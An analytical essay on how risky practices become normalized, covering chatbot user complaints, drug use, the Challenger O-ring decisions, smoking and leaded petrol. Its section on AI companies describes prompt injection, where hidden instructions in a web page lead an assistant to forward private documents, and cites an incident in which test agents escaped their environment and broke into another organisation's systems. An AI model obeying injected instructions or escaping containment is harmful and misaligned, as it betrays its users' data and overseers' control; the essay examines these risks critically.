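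These complaints are hard to use as evidence of harm. The women were objecting to the loss of something they valued, and an abrupt change in a companion's behaviour could cause real distress. But dependence on the companion could also be harmful, and *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius et al., 2022) had already examined mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika. A company that tried only to reduce complaints might remove a restriction that was protecting some of its users. It might also avoid changing anything that people had grown attached to.

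### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Posts on a public forum can show how complaints change over a longer period. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic without a preset list, and a language model labelled the posts. The study then tracked how common each topic was over time.

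| Posts | January 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help that asked how to use ChatGPT or sought guidance | 61% | 26% |
| Requests for help that said ChatGPT was not working as expected | 17% | 32% |
| Posts using "bot" or "chatbot" that discussed psychological effects on people | 1% | 24% |
| All posts that described using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% |

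Dai and colleagues see the change in requests for help as a sign of domestication. Early users wanted to know what to do with ChatGPT, while later users had firm expectations and posted when it failed to meet them. Posts about basic problems such as logging in became less common, as did posts about programming and posts that speculated about future AI. Posts about more advanced matters, such as organising old chats, became more common.

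The researchers argue that people post about what they think is worth posting. A person might tell the forum the first time ChatGPT fixes their code, but is unlikely to do so the hundredth time. Fewer posts about programming could therefore mean that more people program with ChatGPT and take it for granted. Similarly, users who have come to expect invented citations may stop mentioning them even though the citations still cause trouble. Posts can also decline for other reasons. Dai and colleagues note that programmers may have moved to more specialised forums.

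The rise from 17% to 32% also doesn't mean there were more complaints. If the forum had 200 requests for help in one month and 100 in a later month, complaints would have fallen from 34 (17% of 200) to 32 (32% of 100), even though their share almost doubled.

It also does not show that individual users changed. The posts came from 89,346 people, most of whom posted only once, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters. Hicke and Tomlinson found that most of the change in their results came from new users who behaved differently. Similarly, newcomers to the forum in 2025 may have already known what a chatbot was for.

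Reddit's users are more likely than average to be young, male, white and educated, so the forum is a poor guide to how common a problem is among ChatGPT users in general. It is more useful for noticing that a problem exists. Only 32 people had posted more than 50 times, so the posts don't come mainly from a few obsessive users.

### Emotional use and the anger over GPT-5

Posts about emotional support and about attachment to ChatGPT both began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Posts about attachment made up 0.6% of the forum in January 2023 and peaked at 3.8% in April 2025. Only 364 posts fell into both categories, out of 2,253 about support and 2,926 about attachment.

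The timing suggests that GPT-4o played a part, but doesn't prove it. The method allowed a trend to change direction only at one of 12 major OpenAI releases, so it couldn't have placed the change between them. In April 2024, OpenAI had also begun to give ChatGPT a memory of past conversations. Dai and colleagues don't claim to have shown what caused the rise.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. In the week after the launch, the forum received about 700 posts a day, up from its usual 125. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts complaining about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. Yet OpenAI's researchers had classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about companionship or social and emotional matters.

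Dai and colleagues take this gap as evidence that emotional use mattered more to people than its small share of messages implied. It probably did, but the complaints also reflect whose routines the change upset. People attached to GPT-4o's personality had lost it, while those who used ChatGPT for spreadsheets could carry on much as before. As with Replika, the people complaining wanted the old behaviour back. Their posts were good evidence of how much they relied on GPT-4o, but not of whether that reliance was good for them.

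### Spotting the change earlier

Dai and colleagues also asked whether anyone could have noticed the rise in emotional use at the time. They designed a monitoring method called PuLSE and ran it on the old posts in date order, as if each day's posts had just arrived. It works like this:

1. Software learns the main topics from an initial set of posts, in this case the forum's first 16 weeks.
2. Each day, it checks whether those topics still describe the new posts well. If they no longer do, it learns a new set from everything posted so far. This happened three times in the study.
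3. A person chooses which topics to watch.
4. The system raises an alert when there is strong evidence that a topic has become more than 5% more common than it was before the watch began.

Checking every day with an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms likely. If the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one over 100 independent days is 99.4%. PuLSE uses tests designed for repeated checking, which keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm about the chosen topics below a fixed limit, set at 10%.

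The earliest alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, more than five months after GPT-4o's release. The model's behaviour drew wide public attention only six months later, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

The researchers already knew that therapy was worth watching, but an observer in 2024 might have picked something else. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, but few people would have seen them as a warning. The result also depended on how well the software had learned the topic. When it used the topics from the first 16 weeks, it never raised an alert about therapy.

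OpenAI had already discussed the risk of emotional reliance in a safety document for GPT-4o in August 2024. The alert would have added evidence that this kind of use was growing outside the company's own tests. But PuLSE measures how often people mention a subject, not whether they are being harmed. Among posts about therapy that weren't also about attachment, a fifth told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact. Someone would still have had to find out whether ChatGPT was helping those people as much as they thought.

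## How does a known risk come to be treated as ordinary?

A practice is normalized when even people who avoid it come to treat it as ordinary. Normalization therefore involves more people than domestication, which a household can do without anyone else's approval. Researchers in at least three fields have used the term. Sociologists studying drug use asked whether non-users had stopped objecting to it. Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, asked how NASA engineers got used to damage they had never expected. Health researchers asked what it takes to make a new tool part of everyday work.

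### Drug use in north-west England

In 1991 researchers from the University of Manchester began surveying 776 14-year-olds about alcohol and illegal drugs. They repeated the survey every year until the participants were 18, and again when they were about 22. Drug use was common among both sexes and all social classes, which was hard to reconcile with theories that treated it as a sign of delinquency or illness. In their 1998 book *Illegal Leisure*, Howard Parker, Judith Aldridge and Fiona Measham argued that some recreational drug use had become normal to young people, including many who never took drugs.

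*The Normalization of 'Sensible' Recreational Drug Use* (Parker, Williams and Aldridge, 2002) set out five dimensions for judging that claim and reported the results of the final survey.

| Dimension | Measure | Age 14 | Age 18 | Age 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Ever offered an illegal drug | 59% | 91% | 93% |
| Trying | Ever taken one | 36% | 63% | 76% |
| Regular use | Taken one in the past month | 20% | 35% | 31% |
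| Attitudes of non-users | Abstainers who approved of or tolerated other people's drug use | no figure | no figure | 62% |
| Cultural accommodation | Treatment of drugs in the media, public opinion and policy | no figure | no figure | no figure |

As evidence of cultural accommodation, Parker and colleagues cited television dramas, comedians and films that treated drug use as familiar, and polls in which most Britons favoured some relaxation of the law on cannabis. They admitted that this dimension was very difficult to assess.

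The attitudes of non-users matter most to the argument, because drug use could be widespread while everyone else strongly disapproved of it. The 62% figure comes from interviews with only about 25 abstainers, which gives it a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way. The survey included 101 abstainers, half of whom had a close friend who had tried cannabis. Those abstainers mixed with people who had used drugs, but they may still have disapproved of it.

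The abstainers' tolerance also had limits. One woman didn't mind people smoking cannabis near her but said she would leave if they used anything harder. Twenty-six percent of participants at age 22 had taken cannabis in the past month, 8% had taken ecstasy and 7% cocaine, and nobody reported taking heroin. Parker and colleagues concluded that cannabis was the only drug that met their criteria.

### Does common use mean acceptance?

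In *Definitely, maybe not?*, Shiner and Newburn (1997) accepted that more young people were trying drugs but found little evidence that young people saw drug use as normal. They argued that the Manchester researchers exaggerated how much drug use there was and, by relying on large surveys, paid too little attention to what drugs meant to young people and to the social rules around drug use. A person can report smoking cannabis in a survey and still feel that it was wrong.

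Parker and colleagues replied that Shiner and Newburn's evidence was poor. The sample was very small, and many of the young people gave their views while attending an anti-drugs workshop. Shiner and Newburn had also combined the opinions of 11-year-olds with those of 16-year-olds. These are serious weaknesses, but they don't make the Manchester evidence on attitudes any stronger. Parker and colleagues accepted that their theory would have severe limitations if users did feel guilty and non-users did reject drugs.

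The dispute is partly about how to interpret people's explanations of their drug use. Askew (2016), in *Functional fun*, distinguishes excuses from justifications. Someone who makes an excuse, such as "I was drunk and my friends talked me into it", accepts that taking the drug was wrong, while someone who offers a justification, such as "it's only at weekends and it doesn't affect my job", rejects the criticism. In a 2011 update of their book, the Manchester researchers argued that people could accept society's values in general and still justify exceptions to them. On that view, drug users who feel a need to explain themselves don't necessarily feel guilty.

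Later researchers mostly stopped asking whether drug use was normal for young people as a whole. Askew describes work by Tracy Shildrick, who found that tolerance of drug use varied with social class and called this differentiated normalization. Askew interviewed 26 drug users aged 30 or over, including a 38-year-old clubber who said that about 90% of her friends took drugs. She might have found far less acceptance among parents at a school gate. Pennay and Measham (2016) write in *The normalisation thesis* that researchers increasingly agreed that normalization differs between groups.

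People who treat a practice as ordinary may still know it is dangerous. Several of the Manchester interviewees said that drug users understood the risks and that the choice was "up to them". Dutch officials in the 1980s adopted normalization as a policy. They thought it unrealistic to eradicate drugs, so they tried to limit the damage. Tolerance can help limit the damage if it lets users talk openly about what has gone wrong, but it can also mean that nobody tells them to stop.

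### Has AI use become normal?

The same five dimensions can be applied to AI use in the United States, though the evidence for two of them is thin.

| Dimension | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Anyone with internet access can open a free chatbot | Little |
| Trying | 72% of adults in the Rutgers survey had used a major AI tool | A random sample that answered the same question |
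| Regular use | AP-NORC found that 11% of adults used chatbots daily, and Pew about a quarter | Figures for each kind of use, such as medical advice |
| Attitudes of non-users | Pew asked non-users why they stayed away | Whether they mind other people using AI |
| Cultural accommodation | Some employers require AI, while judges fine lawyers for filing its invented citations | An agreed measure |

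AI is widely available, many people have tried it, and a fair number use it regularly, but none of that was in dispute. A non-user who worries about privacy may be happy for a colleague to use a chatbot, or may think less of the colleague for it. Pew's question doesn't distinguish the two. A better survey would describe specific situations, such as a doctor using AI to write up an appointment or a friend using it to compose a condolence letter, and ask non-users whether they would object.

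It would also have to separate careful use from careless use, as the Manchester researchers separated cannabis from heroin. Most people would probably see nothing wrong with using a chatbot to draft an email, but acting on its medical advice without checking is a different practice. Unchecked use seems to be common. iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* cites a 2025 report by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which two in three people said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. But Shiner and Newburn thought evidence of how many people do something was insufficient. People who skip the checks may be embarrassed about it, and their colleagues might be annoyed if they knew.

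### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings so that the second would hold if the first failed. Vaughan studied the years of decisions before the accident and used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how people in an organisation gradually accept warning signs as routine.

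The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described those decisions in its 1986 report. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 test, pressure slightly opened a joint that it should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the test proved there was a significant problem, and the shuttle first flew in 1981 with the same basic joint.

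| Date | What happened | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Managers didn't mention it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | NASA managers accepted test evidence that the secondary ring might not work as a backup | NASA listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, then waived its rule requiring a backup |
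| February 1984 | Gas damaged primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and NASA accepted that more might occur |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary rings and heated a secondary ring | Thiokol described the condition as "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas eroded the secondary ring | NASA imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it before every later flight |

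The acceptable amount of erosion rose from zero before the first flight to 0.090 inches by 1984. Thiokol defended this limit with a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed after losing 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5%. A year later, a ring lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, that this should have made NASA doubt its calculations for the other joints too. Mulloy answered that a weak leak test had let a faulty seal through, and that NASA had since strengthened the test.

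The stronger test probably made damage more common. Technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joint, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. In the joints next to the nozzle, the rings had problems on 12% of flights before NASA first raised the test pressure, 56% after the first increase and 88% after the second. Staff at NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could cause holes, but kept the higher pressure to be certain that each ring could seal.

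Vaughan's 1996 book on the Challenger accident describes a cycle in which engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each review started from the damage the previous one had accepted, so people only had to accept O-rings slightly worse than last time and never had to decide to fly with badly eroded ones. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says NASA's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

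### Why the warnings seemed harmless

In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing *Challenger* with the 2003 loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, Vaughan gives three reasons why the danger was less obvious before the *Challenger* accident than after it. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others seemed weak because they came from conditions that looked unlikely to recur, such as the unusual cold of January 1985. Still others became routine, occurring so often that engineers took them as a sign that the rocket was working as predicted.

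The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each launch had a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be about 29% (0.95^24). Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette.

On the night before the launch, engineers and managers also made the mistake of plotting temperatures only for the flights with ring damage, and they saw no clear pattern. When the Commission included the flights without damage, it counted damage on three of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F.

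The Commission mostly blamed poor decisions by managers, but Vaughan argues that the people involved followed the rules and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe. She emphasises pressure to launch on schedule and what she calls structural secrecy, the way an organisation's division of work can hide how serious a problem is. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis of the O-ring damage had shrunk to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature.

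The *Columbia* disaster is good evidence for her view. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting it for years, and NASA staff had come to regard this as acceptable in much the same way. *Columbia* was lost seventeen years after *Challenger*, and NASA had moved or retired the managers it held responsible for the earlier disaster, so replacing individuals had not been enough to prevent another.

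But not everyone at NASA and Thiokol had accepted the damage as normal. Ray had objected as early as 1977. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company's vice president in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew, and in October a colleague opened a memo with the word "HELP!". The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' advice not to launch below 53°F. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew the history of the O-rings. Both could be partly right, since a manager might know that there had been some erosion without knowing how worried the engineers were. Either way, normalization is only part of the explanation, because some people saw the danger and could not stop the launch.

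### Are AI companies doing the same?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were normalizing deviance. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes him as saying that companies know language models are unreliable but increasingly let them act without human oversight, because nothing went wrong last time. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". His main example was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as a web page. If an AI assistant can read its user's email and send messages, a hidden instruction might get it to forward private documents.

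Rehberger's point about past success is strong. A million ordinary conversations without an incident are good evidence that ordinary conversations are fairly safe, but not that attacks will fail, because an attacker looks for the one input that will work and may not have tried yet. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about the problem until an attack caused serious economic harm and made headlines.

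In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies with NASA before *Challenger*, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes. They find four common features: pressure to release products, reassurance from past success, structural secrecy and weak independent oversight. At least one serious warning now counts against the AI companies' record of success. The paper cites an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another organisation's systems.

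One weakness of the comparison with NASA is that AI companies have few established standards, so it's often unclear what they are deviating from. NASA had a written requirement for a backup seal, and officials had to sign a waiver to depart from it. Barkett and colleagues recognise this difference and argue that it makes matters worse, because common practice becomes the standard. That may be true, but never setting a limit is a different problem from setting one and repeatedly moving it.

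AI models also change much more than the shuttle's joints did. If a new model makes far fewer mistakes than the last one, checking less of its work can be sensible. Rehberger's criticism applies when a company's only evidence of improvement is that nothing bad has happened. Many AI mistakes are also easy to fix. A company takes a much smaller risk by letting an AI system sort its meeting notes without supervision than by letting it make payments.

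NASA's engineers could inspect most of the boosters after each flight and measure the damage. A company whose AI assistant follows a hidden instruction may never find out, so its staff may have no warning signs to get used to. The danger could be just as great, but ignorance rather than normalization would then explain the company's continued reliance on the assistant.

Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that ended in disaster, and they accept that such cases can't show how often drift leads to failure. Organisations that relaxed their standards without disaster, or noticed in time, rarely attract a public inquiry. There is also no record of decisions inside AI companies comparable to the Commission's report. The best test would be to look for a company that loosened a limit after a bad result. Suppose a company decides not to release any assistant that fails more than 1% of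 simulated attacks. Its new model fails 1.5%, and managers raise the limit to 2%. If they had no new evidence that 2% was safe, their decision would closely resemble the O-ring decisions.

### The work of making a tool routine

Normalization can also be deliberate. Hospitals often buy technology that staff then ignore, and normalization process theory is meant to explain why some new practices become routine while others don't. *Development of a theory of implementation and integration* (May, Mair and colleagues, 2009) sets out the theory in full. The theory's central claim is that practices become routine through "people working, individually and collectively, to enact them", as quoted in *Validation of the German Normalisation Process Theory Measure G-NoMAD*. This is nearly the opposite of the drift Vaughan described, in which people accepted a little more damage each time without meaning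 to change their standards.

The theory has four components. An AI scribe, which listens to doctors and patients and drafts the medical notes, can illustrate them:

- Coherence means making sense of the tool. Doctors need to understand what the scribe is for and how it differs from typing the notes themselves.
- Cognitive participation means getting people to commit to it. A respected consultant might persuade the rest of the ward to try it.
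- Collective action means doing the work that the tool requires. Somebody has to connect the scribe to the records system, and the doctors have to agree on who corrects its drafts.
- Reflexive monitoring means judging the results. The ward might compare the time saved with the number of errors found.

*Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* used these components to analyse interviews with ten junior doctors who had tried such a scribe on simulated ward rounds. None had used one before, but all had used chatbots or similar tools outside work, so they may already know some of what a hospital would need to teach them. But they were describing the work they expected a real scribe to involve, so the study can't show whether the scribe would become routine or what would happen to its mistakes.

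*Anticipated Barriers and Facilitators to the Implementation of an AI Tool* examined a system that advises hospitals on where to place air-cleaning equipment. Organisational staff were optimistic about it, while clinicians and infection-control staff were more cautious. Participants thought local champions could help, and that making the tool compulsory might work but would be risky. This study, too, concerned expectations, not actual use.

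Reflexive monitoring is the part of the theory most relevant to harm. A ward that keeps counting an AI scribe's errors can notice if they increase. But a tool can become routine even if the people judging it look only at the time it saves. The theory explains how a practice becomes routine, whether or not it is good, so a hospital could follow it carefully and still end up routinely using a tool that puts errors in its notes.

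### How smoking stopped being ordinary

Parker and colleagues gave smoking as an example of normalization in reverse. Smokers were a majority only briefly in the twentieth century, but cigarettes became an ordinary part of life because non-smokers tolerated them. By 2002 that tolerance was fading, and smokers had fewer places to smoke and faced more disapproval. Cigarettes were still easy to buy and millions of people still smoked every day, so the biggest change was in non-smokers' attitudes.

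Evidence on passive smoking helped bring this about. As long as smoking seemed to harm only smokers, non-smokers who objected could seem to be interfering in someone else's choice. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study of more than 90,000 non-smoking wives. Those whose husbands smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day were about twice as likely to die of lung cancer as those whose husbands didn't smoke. In 1986 the US Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. Smoking near other people now counted as harming them, which gave non-smokers a much stronger reason to object.

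The evidence also gave governments a new reason to act. In 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all enclosed workplaces, including pubs, mainly to protect the people who worked there. Bar workers could avoid the smoke only by giving up their jobs, so the argument for a ban didn't depend on whether smokers understood the risks to themselves.

Medical evidence can't be the whole explanation, because some restrictions came first. Minnesota passed a law in 1975 that required no-smoking areas in many public places, six years before Hirayama's study. Many people disliked the smell, and as fewer people smoked, there were more non-smokers to complain. Bans probably also changed attitudes. Once people were used to pubs without smoke, a lit cigarette indoors would have seemed stranger.

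Drug use in England also suggests that use and acceptance can change independently. Askew reports that drug use declined slowly after the turn of the century, most clearly among people aged 16 to 24, although it rose in some older groups. The decline does not show that young people became less tolerant of drugs. Likewise, growth in AI use does not show that non-users have come to accept it.

Non-users could turn against some uses of AI if they had good evidence that those uses harmed them. But some of these harms are harder to notice than smoke in a bar, where workers could see who was smoking. A patient whose medical notes contain an AI scribe's mistake may not know about the mistake, or even that a scribe was being used. The women in Grok's sexualised pictures were more like the bar workers, because the images were public and carried the name of the account that had made them.

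## Which products stayed in use for decades after their harms were known?

Cigarettes, leaded petrol and cars all stayed in everyday use for decades after people learned they could kill. Cigarettes mainly harmed smokers, but the damage took so long to appear that manufacturers could dispute its cause. Lead from petrol harmed people who lived near traffic, few of whom could detect it. Deaths from cars were immediate and obvious, so people argued mostly about who was to blame. Eventually smoking declined, refiners took the lead out of petrol, and cars became much safer while people drove more than ever.

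### The cancer scare of the 1950s

Americans smoked an average of 54 cigarettes each in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, according to government figures reprinted by CancerNetwork. By the early 1950s, several studies had found that people with lung cancer were much more likely to smoke than similar people without it. Researchers then began following smokers and non-smokers over time. In June 1954 the American Cancer Society reported that heavy smokers in a study of 180,000 older men were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of non-smokers.

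CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), a report of the US Surgeon General, describes a 1954 Gallup poll in which 83% of people had recently heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% thought that it did. Seventy percent called smoking harmful, but most of them were thinking of coughs, tiredness or nerves, and only 7% mentioned cancer. Smoking per adult dipped in 1953 and 1954, then rose every year until 1963.

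In December 1953, the heads of the big tobacco companies met to plan a joint response with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in newspapers across the country. It promised to put people's health first and to pay for research, and said, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill & Knowlton's founder, John Hill, had persuaded the companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. Their new research committee hired a respected scientist, Clarence Cook Little, who publicly questioned the evidence against cigarettes.

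Historians often call this manufactured doubt, where a company funds or promotes uncertainty to make the evidence against its product look weaker than it is. It worked partly because some of the uncertainty was real. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for 30 years, and scientists disagreed about whether observing smokers was enough to prove causation. But in 1959 a group of leading public health scientists reviewed the main objections and found the evidence overwhelming. They thought people would have accepted the same evidence about a new product that didn't have hundreds of millions of users and a large industry behind it.

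In a government survey in 1966, more than 60% of smokers agreed that the link between smoking and cancer was "not yet proved". Well over half also thought that most people would not be convinced until the tobacco industry itself admitted that smoking was harmful, which gave the companies a good reason not to admit it. The CDC report concludes that the industry's campaign slowed the fall in smoking, but doesn't estimate by how much. Smokers also had their own reasons to doubt the evidence. More educated non-smokers were more likely to accept that scientists had proved the link to disease, whereas more educated smokers were more sceptical.

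Smoking fell much earlier among doctors than among the public. About 60% of doctors smoked in 1949, but only 30% did by 1964, when 53% of American men still smoked regularly. Doctors could judge the studies for themselves, which suggests that the evidence could change behaviour when people understood it. However, a survey in Oregon found that doctors who had quit before 1964 were more likely than later quitters to give physical symptoms as their reason, so some may have been responding to their own symptoms rather than the research.

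### Filters and "light" cigarettes

Tobacco companies also changed the product, which meant that worried smokers could switch brands instead of quitting. Filtered cigarettes grew from about 1% of US production in 1950 to about half by 1960. In the 1970s, advertisements began to emphasise low tar and nicotine readings, and used words such as "light" and "mild".

The readings came from machines that took puffs of a fixed size. Smokers who wanted more nicotine could inhale more deeply, smoke more cigarettes or cover the air holes in the filter with their fingers. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the new designs had done much to reduce disease. Smokers were unlikely to discover this themselves, because light cigarettes tasted milder and any cancer would appear decades later.

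Health officials had helped promote the idea behind light cigarettes, so the industry was not solely responsible for it. In 1966, a group of experts convened by the Surgeon General recommended lower tar and nicotine. Two years later, a government leaflet called "If You Must Smoke …" advised people to choose cigarettes with less of both. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan a less hazardous cigarette. Officials assumed that the companies wanted to sell safer cigarettes and knew how to make them.

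The tobacco industry's internal documents later gave reason to doubt its good faith. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document for a major British tobacco company, which showed that companies knew voluntary agreements, such as their marketing codes, were ineffective. They supported these agreements to avoid binding rules and gain credibility with governments. Researchers published the first study of such documents only in 1995, more than 40 years after the Frank Statement.

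### What made people smoke less?

The figures below show how slowly smoking declined after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men.

| Year | Cigarettes per adult | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 54 | Most tobacco users preferred cigars, pipes or chewing tobacco |
| 1963 | 4,345 | The last year before the Surgeon General's report |
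| 1966 | 4,197 | Warnings appeared on cigarette packets |
| 1970 | 3,969 | The last full year of cigarette advertising on US television and radio |
| 1981 | 3,836 | An official review found that many Americans still knew little about the risks |
| 1993 | 2,538 | Cigarette prices began to fall |
| 1995 | 2,515 | Consumption had barely changed in two years |
| 2012 | about 1,200 | Many places had high taxes and smoke-free laws |

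The 1964 report received enormous publicity, but two years later adults were smoking only about 3% less than in 1963. In a 1966 poll, just 40% of people called smoking a major cause of lung cancer. Congress required packets to warn only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". For four years, the same law also stopped the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, from taking new action on cigarette advertisements.

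Repeated publicity on television may have had more effect. In 1967 the lawyer John Banzhaf persuaded regulators to require broadcasters who carried cigarette advertisements to give airtime to the case against smoking as well. The three main networks showed 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968. Cigarette consumption fell by about 5% between 1966 and 1970, though other changes in those years may have contributed.

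In 1971 a new law removed cigarette advertisements from television and radio. Broadcasters no longer had to show anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption rose again for a while. Tobacco companies moved much of their advertising into magazines, where their spending rose from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976. One study found that major magazines cut their coverage of smoking and health by 65% after the ban. The law may therefore have left people with less information about the risks.

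Price has a clearer effect. Economists usually estimate that in rich countries a 10% price rise reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%. In the United States, consumption had been falling by an average of 108 cigarettes per adult each year, but from 1993 to 1995 it fell by fewer than 12 a year. A government analysis reprinted by CancerNetwork linked the slowdown to a 10.4% fall in the real price of a packet.

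By a rough calculation, cheaper cigarettes could explain about half of the slowdown. Two more years at the earlier pace would have reduced consumption by 216 cigarettes per adult, but it fell by only 23, a difference of 193. On the usual estimate, a 10.4% price cut would raise consumption by about 4%, or roughly 105 cigarettes per adult.

Smoke-free workplaces also reduced smoking. In 2002 Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 studies and found that a complete workplace ban was associated with a fall of about four percentage points in the share of employees who smoked. Employees who kept smoking had about three fewer cigarettes a day. Such bans affected even smokers who doubted the evidence, because they had to go outside to smoke.

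These estimates can't be added together, because each measure made the others easier to introduce. Voters who accepted that smoking caused cancer were probably more willing to support higher taxes, and the evidence on passive smoking helped justify smoke-free laws. CDC's *Cigarette Smoking Among Adults* reports that the share of adults who smoked fell by 0.5 percentage points a year from 1965 to 1985 and by 1.1 points a year from 1987 to 1990. Information may therefore have reduced smoking more by changing policy than by persuading individual smokers, many of whom were addicted and struggled to quit.

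### Deaths from making leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, the sharp noise they make when fuel burns too early. Preventing knocking let manufacturers build more powerful and efficient engines. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in February 1923, under the name "Ethyl".

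Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when it was first added to gasoline. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) quotes a chemist's letter of October 1922 warning the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". An assistant surgeon general wanted the service to run experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. Some AI developers today also expect to learn about a product's risks by releasing it.

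General Motors instead paid for a study by another government agency, the Bureau of Mines. The agreement kept the press from hearing about the work in progress, and officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case the letters leaked. By the summer of 1924, the bureau had agreed to publish nothing without approval from the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the fuel.

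Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, in a section that made tetraethyl lead. Another 35 of the section's 49 workers suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. A supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane from working too hard, and Midgley blamed workers for ignoring safety instructions. At a press conference he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead to show that it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning. The local prosecutor thought many of the Bayway men had not known about the danger.

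These deaths brought a quick response. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol, and newspapers uncovered more deaths at other plants. On 20 May 1925, the Surgeon General brought companies, scientists and trade unions to a conference in Washington. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Critics wanted the companies to prove the additive was safe before selling any more. By the end of the meeting, the Ethyl Corporation had agreed to suspend sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

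### Why leaded petrol came back

The committee had about seven months. It compared drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities who worked with leaded petrol to others who didn't, and also tested men from factories with heavy lead dust. The study covered 252 people. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), some of the workers had damaged red blood cells, but none had the obvious signs of lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, and sales resumed.

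The committee also warned that wider use might create dangers its study could not detect, including chronic disease after years of exposure. It urged Congress to fund further research by the Public Health Service, but this never happened. For about 40 years, nearly all research on the subject came from industry-funded scientists led by Robert Kehoe, the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation.

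Kehoe argued that lead occurred naturally in the human body and did no harm below a certain level, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. His threshold was for symptoms that a doctor could notice in a physical examination, so it could miss effects such as a small loss of intelligence. Kehoe's approach to criticism resembled the tobacco companies' later demands for stricter proof, and The Nation (2000) argues that the lead companies provided the model. Other writers credit the tobacco companies with creating the methods that other industries copied. The sugar industry could also have been the source, since it set up a research foundation in 1943 whose first scientific director moved to the tobacco companies' research committee in 1954.

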